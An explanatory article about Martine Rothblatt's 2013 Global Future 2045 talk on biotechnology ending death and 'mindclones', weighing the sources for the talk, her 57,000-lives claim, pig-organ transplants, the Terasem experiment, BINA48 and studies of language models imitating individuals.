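# Martine Rothblatt's talk at the Global Future 2045 congress in New York, June 2013

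## The congress, the speaker and the surviving record of the talk

Martine Rothblatt is an American lawyer and entrepreneur who started a satellite radio company and later a biotechnology company, United Therapeutics. In June 2013 she spoke in New York at the second Global Future 2045 International Congress (GF2045), a two-day meeting about using technology to extend human life, if possible without limit. She argued that the real goal of biotechnology is to end death, and that the next step is to move a person's mind out of a failing body and into software. She calls the resulting software mind a "mindclone".

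### Itskov and the Avatar Project

Dmitry Itskov, a Russian internet entrepreneur then 32 years old, organized the congress. According to MIT Technology Review, Itskov had gone through a "spiritual change" a couple of years earlier, stopped collecting $20,000 watches and resolved to create a new species free of the limits of biology. In February 2011 he founded a movement called Russia 2045, known abroad as the 2045 Initiative. It claimed more than 30,000 supporters by the end of 2013, according to Koene and Tuchina (2013), whose review of the congress, *Второй международный конгресс «Глобальное будущее 2045»*, appeared in a Russian journal. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, was the Initiative's science director, and Maria Tuchina worked on the congress staff.

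The Initiative's main scientific undertaking was the Avatar Project, a four-stage plan to move human personalities into artificial bodies by 2045. By about 2020 a person would steer a humanoid robot with brain signals. By 2025 surgeons would transplant the living brain of someone near death into an artificial body with its own life support. By 2035 an artificial brain would replace the living one and take over the personality. The last stage, due by 2045, was a body made of something like a hologram. A student newspaper's article, *A Dreamer’s Dream of Eternal Life or Pure Madness*, gives the same first three dates, and Fortune's *This is what the world will look like in 2045* (2013) gives 2045 as the deadline for digital immortality.

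In *Global Future 2045*, his longer English review of the congress, Koene gave a reason beyond avoiding death for moving minds to artificial carriers: it could help the species survive. He argued that a growing population uses up its resources and becomes more exposed to epidemics and wars, while natural selection adapts a species slowly, by killing its less fit members. Engineers could back up, repair and modify a mind that ran on an artificial carrier, but they can do none of this with a brain.

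Two of the four dates have now passed. Paralysed people do steer robotic arms through brain implants, but they were already doing so experimentally when the congress met, and nobody has moved a human brain into an artificial body. The Initiative seems never to have held a third congress. A neuroscientist writing in The Conversation's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer* twenty years before the final date, 2045, expected mind uploading to work one day but called that date too optimistic. The neuroscientist would be shocked if it worked within a hundred years but thought two hundred possible.

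Mind uploading means continuing a person's mind on a computer, by any method. The philosopher Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, described two ways this might happen. Technicians could gradually replace the brain part by part, or they could scan it and load the result into a computer. Whole brain emulation, the scanning route worked out in detail, involves mapping the structure and activity of one particular brain and then running a working model of it. Koene distinguishes emulation, which has to reproduce the behavior of one patient's brain, from simulation, which aims at a generic model of how brains behave.

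His roadmap to emulation has four parts:

- repeated experiments to find out how much detail matters (for instance, whether a model can leave out the glial cells that surround the neurons)
- a map of how the neurons connect
- measurements of how each small subsystem turns its inputs into outputs
- a machine to run the whole thing on

Even complete success on all four would not settle whether the person had been preserved. Carboncopies' *Transcending Biology*, a workshop report from a nonprofit that Koene founded, separates whether a model could reproduce a person's mental functions from whether that would count as preserving the person's identity, or life. A yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the second. Rothblatt's proposal is a form of mind uploading but not whole brain emulation, since it works from a record of what a person has said, felt and believed, and needs no brain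 scan. That set her somewhat apart from the neuroscientists on the programme, whom the Initiative had invited specifically to explain the parts of Koene's roadmap.

### Two days at Lincoln Center

The first GF2045 congress met in Moscow for three days in February 2012 and drew more than 1,500 people. The second took place on 15 and 16 June 2013 at Alice Tully Hall, a 1,089-seat auditorium in Lincoln Center, and cost $3 million, including payments to speakers. MIT Technology Review counted more than 230 journalists; Koene and Tuchina put the number above 250. If the hall was about full, roughly a fifth of the people there were journalists.

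The congress had an unusual mix of speakers, including George Church, a Harvard geneticist, and Ed Boyden, who builds tools for controlling neurons at MIT. Both had stood with President Obama two months earlier at the launch of the government's $100 million brain-mapping programme. Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California presented a chip that does part of the work of a rat's hippocampus, the region that turns short-term memories into long-term ones. The futurist Ray Kurzweil spoke about immortality by 2045. A Tibetan lama, a rabbi, a yoga master and a retired Orthodox archbishop appeared together on a panel. Fortune pointed out that speaking at the congress did not amount to endorsing the Avatar Project. Berger, however, told MIT Technology Review that although he had never wanted to become a machine, parts of his body were starting to break down and he would do it if he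 needed to.

The organisers had planned to show a realistic robotic head of Itskov as the centrepiece. It was made by the roboticist David Hanson, whose company had earlier built BINA48, a talking head of Rothblatt's wife. According to Robohub's *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today*, headlines before the event had promised the world's most human-like android. The head arrived late and stayed backstage. Itskov apparently thought it wasn't realistic enough, and his spokeswoman told MIT Technology Review that he had paid a lot of money for it and was not happy. Hanson's talk with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel did not take place either. Dambrot (2013), in *The world according to Itskov*, a two-part report for the science site Phys.org, attributed this to a scheduling conflict. The audience did see an android double of the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, which at least two reporters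 at first mistook for Ishiguro himself. At the end of the presentation it announced, in its maker's voice, that it would speak at the next year's congress without human help.

The press was amused on the whole. MIT Technology Review's writer had phoned the American Psychiatric Association beforehand to ask whether wanting to become a machine was a recognised disorder. The article compared the proceedings to a religion, with climate disaster and overpopulation as the sin and life as a peaceful, undying machine as the rapture. The comparison fits the order of events, since the first morning opened with catastrophe and moved on to deliverance, but it is no argument against Berger's chip, and the article took the laboratory work seriously. Orselli writes in *Do You Want to Live Forever?* that he attended on behalf of an American museums' association, expecting robots and space travel, and was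 surprised to find himself among people who wanted to upload their minds. Robohub complained that reporters had focused on the androids and missed Itskov's stated purpose, which was to warn about science advancing without regard for what people might lose. The reporters were not solely to blame for that, given what the organisers had advertised.

### Rothblatt's career before the talk

Rothblatt had standing at the congress because she had already built things that sounded unlikely. She founded Sirius Satellite Radio, which broadcast radio programmes to cars by satellite. Her daughter was then diagnosed with pulmonary hypertension, a life-threatening disease of the blood vessels in the lungs. Rothblatt set up a foundation to look for a cure before founding United Therapeutics in 1996 to develop drugs for the disease. By the time of the congress, the company was also working on replacement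 organs, including 3D-printed artificial lungs. Bok notes in *Off the Cuff*, an interview for the Oberlin student newspaper, that Rothblatt was the highest-paid female chief executive in the United States in 2013.

Rothblatt's doctorate was in medical ethics, with a dissertation on transplanting organs and tissues between species, and she was not a bench scientist. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, she said she led on the large questions, such as whether to develop a medicine at all, and delegated the thousands of smaller decisions that follow. Much of her earlier work had been legal and diplomatic. She represented radio astronomers' interests before the Federal Communications Commission and led the International Bar Association's effort to bring a draft treaty on the human genome to the United Nations. That experience is relevant to the talk, part of which concerned how to get governments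 and the public to accept mindclones.

Rothblatt also founded the Terasem Movement, which promotes the extension of life through technology and had been collecting personal records for future mindclones for years before the congress. She therefore already had an organisation devoted to the idea when she addressed Itskov's audience, and the following year she published a book on it, *Virtually Human*. The anthropologist Farman (2019), in *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, places ventures like Terasem among a wider group of projects that look forward to a world where the line between mind, life and non-living matter has disappeared.

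### What is known of the talk

Nobody seems to have published a transcript of the talk. The Initiative released a video in January 2015. The other records are a handful of short written accounts, which differ even on the talk's title.

Koene gives the talk's title as "The Goal of Biotechnology is the End of Death". Sterling, the editor in chief of *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News* (GEN), gives the same title in *Brain Engineering, CRISPRs, Mindclone* (2013), a report published within a week of the congress. Live Science's *The Singularity Is Near* (2013) has "Purpose" instead of "Goal". 33rd Square's *Martine Rothblatt Explains How The Goal of Technology is the End of Death* (2015), a blog post about the newly released video, has "Technology" in its headline but quotes Rothblatt as saying "biotechnology". Koene and Sterling are very probably right, because Koene was science director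 of the organization that ran the event and gives most of the other talks their formal titles too.

The quotations are harder to judge because the three accounts match too closely to come from separate notes. Sterling and 33rd Square both quote Rothblatt as saying that "the vanguard of biotechnology is in the digital domain", and both continue with nearly the same long sentence about transplanting a mind from a diseased brain to a "computational substrate". Koene's summary has no quotation marks, but it matches another passage in 33rd Square almost word for word, including the phrase "the victory of disease over life". Either Rothblatt read from a script and all three writers had access to a recording, or they all copied from an abstract that the congress handed out.

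An abstract is the more likely source, because Sterling's version of the sentence ends "i.e., a mindclone", and people write "i.e." far more often than they say it. He also quotes the congress's publicity at the start of his report, so he evidently had its written material.

The Russian reviews support the same conclusion. Koene and Tuchina quote Rothblatt as calling on the audience to use every opportunity to carry out the Avatar Project, as a positive contribution to building the future as it should be. 33rd Square uses almost the same phrase to describe what Rothblatt was working towards, but doesn't present it as her words. The phrase reads like a line from an abstract that the reviewers turned into speech. Their second Russian review, *О новой стратегии развития человечества* (2013), words the same quotation slightly differently. Quotation marks in these reviews don't guarantee that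 Rothblatt said the sentence.

In English, Rothblatt's goal is to end "unwanted, non-violent and non-accidental death", meaning death from disease and ageing, but both Russian reviews say she promised an end to unwanted, violent and accidental death. The Russian is almost certainly a mistranslation, because medicine cannot abolish murder or car crashes and Koene's own English review has the narrower version. The Russian reviews are imprecise about other claims too. Koene wrote in English that by 2018 it would be feasible to begin a project to emulate a fruit fly's brain, but the second Russian review says he predicted that such a project would be carried out by then.

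Live Science is the most useful check because its report includes details missing from the shared passages. It says the conference "took a surreal turn" when Rothblatt came on stage. She explained that a mindclone starts from a "mindfile", an online store of a person's personality, which she said people already have in forms such as Facebook. Software she called "mindware" would run the mindfile, and she said the first company to develop it would have the success of "a thousand Googles". A 33rd Square post based on the video also reports the mindfile, the mindware and the mention of Facebook, so those parts of the talk are well supported. The post's unquoted paraphrases deserve more caution because it appeared after *Virtually Human* and names the book.

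Sterling called Rothblatt's session "by far, the most fascinating presentation" and told an audience of biotechnology professionals not to dismiss her before considering her record. He did not say she had convinced him. He left the congress sceptical about much of what he had heard, and curious to see which projects would work out and which would "descend into obscurity".

Other accounts omit the talk. Dambrot's two-part report covers most of the speakers but never mentions Rothblatt. The timetable in Black Tie International Magazine's *Global Future 2045 International Congress* has several blank slots and no entry for her, though a photograph on the same page shows her with the archbishop. The day, length and exact wording of the talk remain unconfirmed in print. A volume of proceedings might have settled these details, but Carboncopies' *Lectures* page describes it as an advance release,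 version 0.71a, with transcripts of only some of the talks. The volume's *Acknowledgements* list Rothblatt among the speakers and credit six volunteer transcribers, one of them anonymous, without saying which talks they transcribed.

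## The argument that biotechnology aims to end death

The argument at the centre of the talk, as 33rd Square quotes it, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Biotechnologists undertake to cure diseases.
2. Death is generally "the victory of disease over life".
3. So the ultimate goal of biotechnology is to end at least "unwanted, non-violent and non-accidental death".

Each adjective in the conclusion excludes a class of deaths. "Unwanted" excludes deaths people choose, for instance by refusing treatment. "Non-violent" excludes murder and war, and "non-accidental" excludes car crashes, falls and drownings. That leaves death from illness and, if it counts as an illness, from old age. The words "at least" allow for ending other kinds of death too. A copy of someone's mind stored elsewhere would survive a crash that killed the body, so the second half of the talk covers deaths that the argument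 in the first half leaves out.

With the qualifiers, the "end of death" falls well short of immortality. If accidents and violence killed one person in two thousand every year and nothing else killed anyone, everyone would still die eventually, after living two thousand years on average.

Rothblatt said that people rarely even whisper this conclusion. She said it offends political correctness at best, and compared its challenge to accepted religious and moral teaching with Galileo's. Presumably she had in mind religions that teach that God decides when people die, and philosophers who think a life needs an end to have a shape. *The Deconstruction of Death* also predicts that biotechnology will challenge religious doctrines. But it adds that the promise of good health and postponed death brings biotechnology political support and money that few other sciences enjoy, which would be unusual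 for a taboo subject.

Disbelief may explain the resistance better. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation and another speaker at GF2045, asked more than fifty billionaires to fund a longevity prize. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) reports that none of them seemed to believe anyone could reverse ageing. In *Can We and Should We Give Ourselves Indefinite Youth*, the anti-ageing researcher de Grey (2015) complained that ageing had become a hot topic while the research remained marginal. On that account, people gladly discussed defeating ageing but would not pay for it. Any taboo that existed in 2013 has since weakened. The New Yorker counts fewer than a hundred longevity clinics worldwide in 2013 and more than three thousand a decade later.

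### Curing every disease and ending death

Someone can want to cure each disease without wanting to end death. A cardiologist who saves a seventy-year-old expects the patient to die later of something else, and still counts the treatment as a success. Rothblatt's own company, United Therapeutics, describes its purpose in similarly limited terms. Its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, gives the mission as transforming the treatment of rare diseases and expanding the supply of transplantable organs. Rothblatt could answer that the taboo explains why the mission doesn't mention ending death. But if that silence supports her view as well as an open declaration would, neither is much use as evidence.

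Rothblatt's better reply is to ask biotechnologists which fatal disease they would leave uncured. Presumably none of them would name one. If they would cure every disease they could, then fully successful biotechnology would end death from disease, whether or not anyone set out to do so. This seems right, but it only shows what the field would achieve if it never failed, whereas Rothblatt said that ending death was its "real goal".

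Fight Aging!'s *Ladies and Gentlemen, We Are All Dying* (2018) instead argues that medicine has a duty to stop ageing, and that letting it continue would be "barbarism" and a rejection of medicine's core precepts. De Grey's complaint implies that medicine was mostly not fulfilling that duty.

Ageing is also a problem for the second premise. Old people mostly die of specific diseases, but they get many of them because they are old. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, rarely appears before the age of 50, according to United Therapeutics, which is testing a drug for it. A cure would leave the patient with the same ageing heart, kidneys and brain. The argument works only if "disease" means the same thing in both premises. If it includes ageing, the second premise is plausible, but the first becomes doubtful, because most biotechnologists work on particular illnesses.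 If it excludes ageing, the first premise is safe, but the second leaves out the process behind most deaths.

A defender can say that it hardly matters whether ageing is called a disease. If ageing is a build-up of damage, doctors can repair or replace the damaged parts without settling that question. Someone who gets a new kidney at seventy has had one part of their ageing treated. This is a good reply, but it makes the conclusion depend on how many parts of a person doctors can replace.

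It is also unclear whether medicine aims at longer life or at fewer years of illness. Rothblatt's first example of biotechnology's best-loved products was treatments "to forestall blindness", which isn't usually fatal. Trials by her company, United Therapeutics, also suggest a focus on illness. She told Knowledge at Wharton that the most important part of a clinical trial is its endpoint, the result it is set up to measure. In the company's two completed trials for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the main endpoint was the change over a year in how much air patients could forcibly breathe out, and survival was a secondary endpoint. The trial of ralinepag, a newer drug for pulmonary arterial hypertension, mainly measured the time until a patient's condition first worsened. All three trials met their main endpoints in 2025 and 2026. The choice of endpoints is only weak evidence about the company's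 ultimate goal, since a trial that waited for deaths would need more patients and more years.

Health and survival are also hard to separate. A person whose heart, lungs and brain all work well at 95 is unlikely to die of disease that year. To gain healthy years without living longer, people would have to stay well until some fixed age and then die abruptly, and it isn't clear what they would die of. Improving health and extending life are therefore nearly the same goal for fatal diseases, but not for conditions like blindness, arthritis and chronic pain, which a good deal of biotechnology addresses.

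### The 57,000 lives

Rothblatt illustrated the argument with her daughter's disease. She said that the number of people with pulmonary hypertension had risen from 3,000 to 60,000, and that the additional 57,000 would be dead without drugs. She must have meant pulmonary arterial hypertension, the rare form that her daughter has, because pulmonary hypertension from all causes is far more common. Since 57,000 is the difference between the two totals, she was counting every additional patient as a life saved. Rothblatt later told the podcaster Ferriss, in *Dr. Martine Rothblatt*, that the number of American patients had risen from 2,000 to 50,000, and again credited the medicines.

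The numbers in the talk can't be right. When her daughter fell ill, a specialist told Rothblatt that all patients died within two to three years. That roughly matches an American registry from the 1980s, in which half the patients died within 2.8 years of diagnosis. If 3,000 people had the disease at any one time and each lived for two to three years, doctors must have been diagnosing 1,000 to 1,500 new cases a year.

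Seventeen years passed between the founding of United Therapeutics in 1996 and the talk. At 1,500 cases a year, doctors would have found 25,500 new patients. Even if none of these patients or the original 3,000 had died, the total would be 28,500, less than half of 60,000. So at least 31,500 of the 57,000 additional patients need another explanation. Better diagnosis is the obvious candidate, since doctors look harder for a disease once they can treat it. Wider definitions or a real rise in the disease could also contribute.

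In the 1980s registry, 34% of patients were alive five years after diagnosis, compared with 57% in a large American registry that began in 2006. The drugs probably account for much of this improvement, but it could not have increased the number of patients twentyfold. When new cases occur at a steady rate, the number of people living with a disease rises in proportion to how long they survive. If the drugs had tripled average survival, 3,000 patients would eventually have become 9,000.

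The company's own account fits the claim even less well. United Therapeutics says that about 50,000 Americans have the disease and that diagnoses have increased, but that "only a small fraction" of patients get treatment, because the disease is rare and hard to diagnose. The drugs therefore can't be keeping most of those patients alive. The total may also be too high. A French national registry in the early 2000s found about 15 cases per million adults, a rate that would give the United States fewer than 4,000. The larger American figures probably include an estimate of undiagnosed cases.

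None of this means that the drugs don't work. The company's first drug began as a molecule that Glaxo Wellcome had tested unsuccessfully for heart failure. Rothblatt noticed in the published charts that it lowered pressure in the artery between the heart and the lungs but not elsewhere. She licensed it for $25,000 and a tenth of any revenue, and the royalties have since passed a billion dollars. She also told Ferriss that the molecule had saved thousands of lives, which is much more plausible than the figure of 57,000.

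Those patients still have the disease, however. Rothblatt told Knowledge at Wharton that none of the medicines for it, from her company or its competitors, is a cure. At least three and perhaps five things have to go wrong in the body to cause the disease, so a complete cure might have to fix them all. The talk's main example of biotechnology ending death is therefore a case of drugs delaying death.

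### Manufactured and pig-grown organs

Rothblatt told Knowledge at Wharton that patients who receive new lungs never get the disease again, and she described a manufactured organ as a medicine taken just once. Part of her inspiration was her grandmother, who received a pig heart valve in the 1970s. She expected replacement lungs to be as easy to get as artificial hips by about the end of the 2020s, and saw this as an engineering problem that required no new laws of biology.

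The kidney is the furthest along in development of United Therapeutics' pig organs. The company cites about 90,000 Americans waiting for a kidney and only 22,000 transplants from deceased donors in 2024. Its UKidney comes from a pig with ten genetic changes. Engineers add six human genes to help the patient's body tolerate the organ better, and disable four pig genes to reduce the risk of rejection and keep the organ from growing too large.

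In November 2025, United Therapeutics announced that surgeons at NYU Langone Health had performed the first transplant in its EXPAND trial. The trial starts with six patients and can expand to 50 if an independent committee is satisfied with their results after they have had the organ for at least twelve weeks. The registry entry, United Therapeutics' *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the 10 GE Xenokidney*, limits the trial to people who can't have a human kidney or who are more likely to die or go without one for five years than to receive one. No outcome figures from EXPAND seem to be public yet. In a second trial, patients receive a kidney from a pig with one genetic change, along with tissue from the pig's thymus, which should train the patient's immune system to accept the organ.

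The best-documented result so far involves a kidney from a rival company, eGenesis. Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant* reports that Tim Andrews, aged 66, received it in January 2025 and lived without dialysis for 271 days. After about six months, his doctors reduced the drugs suppressing his immune system because he had an infection. The kidney's small blood vessels were then damaged, and the organ failed.

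Surgeons removed the pig kidney in October 2025, after it had worked for a record 271 days. The previous record was 130 days. Andrews went back on dialysis until he got a human kidney the following January, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Pig kidney functions for record 271 days inside man awaiting human transplant*. The hospital's announcement leaves this out. Stein (2026), in *Pig kidneys keep patients alive long enough to get human kidneys*, reported that two patients had by then received human kidneys after first living with pig kidneys. Pig kidneys are useful, but for now they are a temporary treatment until a human organ becomes available.

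Pig heart transplants have been less successful. Surgeons in Maryland transplanted pig hearts from United Therapeutics into two dying patients. The first, in 2022, survived for about two months, and the second, in 2023, for about six weeks. The company also has a liver device that uses a bioengineered organ outside the body to support patients for 48 hours, giving their own livers time to recover. The device met its main endpoint in a small safety trial in January 2026.

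United Therapeutics is investing as though regulators will approve its pig organs. Adkison (2026), in *This company pioneered transplants with genetically modified pig organs*, reported that the company opened a third pig-organ facility, in Houston, on 20 October 2026, for commercial production if they do. Rothblatt's date for when organs would be as common as artificial hips still looks too early, because the leading trial is planned for 50 patients and the longest-lasting pig kidney in a living person failed within a year.

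### From replacing organs to "transplanting the mind"

Even if the engineering succeeds and surgeons can replace every failing kidney, heart, liver and lung, they still couldn't replace a brain with dementia, because a patient who received a new brain would presumably not be the same person. This limit gives Rothblatt a reason to look for a non-biological route, which in the talk was "transplanting the mind" into a computer.

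In an organ transplant the person stays where they are and receives a new part, whereas in Rothblatt's version the person is supposed to move and leave every part behind. The word "transplanting" hides this difference and makes her version sound like the next item on the same list. Neither premise of the end-of-death argument implies that such a move is possible. That conclusion requires another premise, that a person is a pattern (of memories, beliefs, feelings and habits, say) which can leave the brain and continue on some other material.

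Several speakers at GF2045 held some form of this view. Koene reports that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky saw no theoretical objection to copying a human mind onto another platform. Ken Hayworth, who maps the connections between neurons, told the congress that "our identity is encoded in the structural connections among our brain's neurons". Natasha Vita-More, who designs whole-body prostheses, disagreed in part. She called the body "a necessary component of personal identity", though she thought an artificial body would do.

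Rothblatt has to assume more than Hayworth does. Hayworth places the pattern in the brain's wiring, so anyone who wanted to move it would at least know where to find it. A mindfile contains no wiring, so the pattern would have to survive in a record of what the person said, did and felt.

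## How a mindclone was to be made and tested

Rothblatt's method has four steps. A person collects a mindfile, programmers write mindware, the mindware runs on the mindfile to produce a mindclone, and the mindclone can then move into a robot body. In 2013 only the first step could be done with existing technology, and Rothblatt thought most people had already started on it without noticing.

A mindfile is a record of someone's mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. At the congress, Rothblatt named Facebook, computer files and cloud storage as sources for it, according to 33rd Square. In 2014 she told Hiscott, in *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones*, that more than half of a typical American's memories and daily experiences already existed in digital form.

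That claim is hard to believe. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a volunteer's private messages from about ten years, a much larger archive than earlier studies had used. After filtering, it came to 72,652 messages and about 1.16 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 20 messages and 320 tokens a day. People speak well over ten thousand words a day on average. Emails, posts and photographs would have to add an enormous amount to reach half of what a person says, let alone half of what they experience.

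According to the definition in *Virtually Human* that Hiscott quotes, mindware must supply a program that thinks and feels as human minds in general do, then adjust the program's settings until they match the mindfile. Rothblatt compares these settings to the sliders in editing software.

In the talk she predicted "a rapid effort" to develop mindware "over the next two or three decades", which gives a date between 2033 and 2043. Read literally, this predicts only that people will try, so it would be hard to get wrong. She made a bolder prediction to Hiscott, that the first fully conscious mindclone was about 20 years away, or around 2034.

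According to 33rd Square, Rothblatt also argued that AI research, including deep learning, already amounted to developing mindware. The post paraphrases her here, so "deep learning" may be the blogger's addition. The argument makes sense for the first job, since anyone who builds software that converses like a human is working on it, whether or not they have heard of mindclones. Rothblatt expected commerce to pay for the work because people prefer software with a human personality.

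### Outward traces versus brain structure

At the same congress, Koene and Hayworth presented whole brain emulation, which starts from the brain. Hayworth's method is to preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. According to Dambrot, he said that microscopes could already resolve about six nanometres, enough to see each neuron's branches and synapses. He didn't know which molecular details, at the synapses and in the cell nuclei, a scan must capture to keep someone's memory and identity.

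In the abstract of a 2010 talk, which the think tank the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies posted, Rothblatt wrote that people tend "to way overestimate the importance of copying our brain structure". She thought diaries, videos, personality questionnaires and saved conversations would be enough to rebuild minds in "good enough shape to satisfy most everyone".

Rothblatt's route has a practical advantage over mapping a brain, because anyone can start a mindfile today. The first complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain appeared only in 2024, and that brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

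The disadvantage is that different minds can leave the same traces. Suppose a seven-year-old girl breaks her grandmother's vase and lets her brother take the blame. At sixty she still thinks of it whenever he is kind to her, but she has never told anyone or written it down, so it isn't in her mindfile. The mindware might produce a mindclone without the memory, or it might make up a guilty secret, almost certainly the wrong one. Very good mindware might infer from decades of unusually patient messages that she feels she owes her brother something, but many different childhoods could have led to those messages. If Hayworth is right that the brain's wiring encodes identity, a sufficiently detailed scan would copy the memory even if nobody could read it.

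A single gap in a mindfile hardly matters, and Rothblatt could rightly reply that people forget most of their childhood without becoming someone else. But the gaps are not random. People leave out what they are ashamed of and what they never found words for, so the record is biased towards the person they were willing to show, and a Facebook account is more biased in this way than most records.

### The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment

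Rothblatt did propose a way to find out whether a mindclone had worked. She published it in 2012 as the Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment, in the International Journal of Machine Consciousness. The paper appeared in the journal's *Special Issue on Mind Uploading*, alongside work by Koene and Hayworth. An earlier version, Rothblatt (2008), came from a lecture she gave in July 2007. Its hypothesis is that digital "reflections" of a person's consciousness can regenerate that consciousness "when properly processed with mindware". The 2007 procedure was:

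1. Two psychologists separately interview the living person for 25 hours over a year.
2. Two psychologists separately interview the software for another 25 hours over a year.
3. The two teams compare notes. If both put the probability that the consciousness is the same above 80%, the software passes.

In the 2012 version, the psychologists instead begin by reviewing the person's digitised interactions, which they then compare with interviews of software that draws on those same interactions. This makes it possible to test a mindclone of someone who has already died. But because the psychologists judge the software against the record it was built from, they could never discover that the vase was missing from both.

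Rothblatt wanted the hypothesis to meet the standard of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it, but it isn't clear that hers does. She says that stored reflections can regenerate a consciousness if the mindware processes them properly. If the software failed, she could always say that the mindware was not good enough yet or the mindfile was too thin. Popper pointed out that no number of failures can refute a bare claim of existence, such as "there is some program that would do this". A version that named the software, the minimum mindfile and a deadline would pass his test.

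She also proposed a numerical measure, the self-consciousness scales that psychologists introduced in 1975. These are a poor choice because they measure how much attention people pay to their own feelings and to how others see them, which is an ordinary personality trait. A person with a low score is no less conscious than anyone else, and two strangers can easily get the same score. Rothblatt cited retest figures of 0.79 and 0.84 as meaning that a person would get the same score again with a probability of about 0.8. But the figures are correlations, which means only that people who score high the first time tend to score high the second time.

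The 2012 paper concedes two weaknesses. The first is that the endpoint needs firmer parameters, which is serious because Rothblatt considers the endpoint the most important part of a clinical trial. The second is informed consent. The person who makes the mindfile can agree to the experiment, but a conscious mind that emerged from the software would not have agreed to it.

The design also has no control group, which may be a more serious weakness. Psychologists might say "same person" about a mindclone of somebody else of the same age and background, or "different person" about the original person interviewed again two years later. Without knowing how often they would make each mistake, nobody could interpret a pass mark of 80%.

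Rothblatt defines consciousness as the pattern of thinking and feeling typical of a particular person, so on her definition there is little difference between being conscious and resembling that person. But the psychologists would have observed only what the software said. A pass would have established a close resemblance in conversation, and concluding that the software had feelings would require a separate argument. Terasem seems never to have published a result.

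### BINA48

The closest thing to a mindclone in 2013 was BINA48, which 33rd Square calls a prototype. Rothblatt commissioned the talking head from Hanson's company in 2007, and Hanson built it at his laboratory in Plano, Texas. Thirty-two motors under a rubber skin produce 64 facial expressions. It has a microphone, speech recognition, two cameras and face-recognition software for remembering frequent visitors. It converses using a chatbot that combines off-the-shelf and custom programs.

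The journalist Jon Ronson interviewed the robot, BINA48, at Terasem's offices in Vermont. At first its speech was so confused that its caretaker restarted it. Later it answered clearly and accurately about Bina Rothblatt's brother. Ronson wrote that the conversation "often descended into a crazed babble" but had moments of clarity. The accurate answers presumably came from material the family had supplied, so they show that the robot could retrieve part of a mindfile. In 2019 the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat reported that BINA48 had completed university courses but still stumbled in simple conversation.

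BINA48 has also appeared on television and on a conference panel, and has helped teach a class at West Point. These appearances don't test whether it resembles Bina Rothblatt. People who know her would have to compare the two, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. BINA48's failures are also weak evidence against the idea of a mindclone, because a chatbot from 2010 shows little about what later software can do.

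### Imitating people with language models

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made Rothblatt's method easy to try. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. They removed questions that overlapped with the interview. The participants also answered the survey twice, two weeks apart.

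The study first became known for a figure of 85%, which is the model's accuracy divided by how often people repeated their own answers. The researchers have since rerun it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The raw accuracies on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, are easier to interpret:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
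| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics (age, race, politics and so on) | 60.4% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview plus other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always giving the most common answer would score 75% on the measure that produced the well-known 85% figure. The interview still plainly helps, and together with the survey answers it closes about two thirds of the gap between predictions from demographics and the person's own consistency.

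Two other results from Park and colleagues are relevant to mindfiles. When they removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a small amount of material provides most of the benefit. What people said about themselves helped to predict their opinions, but not their choices in five economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model given interviews and surveys was off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21.

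Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of 1,784 Americans, each of whom had answered more than 500 questions, and ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's, so near misses earned partial credit. The twins scored 74.8%, a model with only demographic facts 74.6%, a model with no personal information 73.4%, and random answers 62.9%. In Rothblatt's terms, the general human program accounted for 10.5 of the 11.9 points by which the twins beat random answers, and setting the sliders for each person added the other 1.4.

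Personal information helped more on another measure, which was how well the twins reproduced who scored higher than whom. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 for the full twins, against 0.08 with no personal information, where 1 would be perfect. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results with 500 members of a German household panel and 183 questions held back from the model. Across 60 combinations of model and method, their best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation was 0.59. The most likely reason for the difference is that their test questions came from the same panel survey as the personal data, whereas Peng and colleagues used fresh experiments. If so, the imitation is good at completing a survey the person has partly answered but much weaker in new situations, which a mindclone meant to carry on someone's life would face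 most of the time.

Surveys also miss how a mindclone talks, which a widow or a friend would notice. In *IMPersona* (2025), judges who knew the person being imitated mistook the best system for a human in 44% of trials. That system had extra training on the person's messages and a memory of past events. The best system that used only written instructions was mistaken for a human in 25% of trials.

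Guo and colleagues asked seven acquaintances of their volunteer, all friends for at least three years, to rank written replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The friends most often ranked the real reply first. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, significantly preferred one of the machine's versions to the real reply. The researchers used a small model, and a larger one might fool more friends, but the contrast shows why praise from strangers is weak evidence for a mindclone. Adding older messages stopped helping after about eight years' worth, perhaps because the volunteer had changed.

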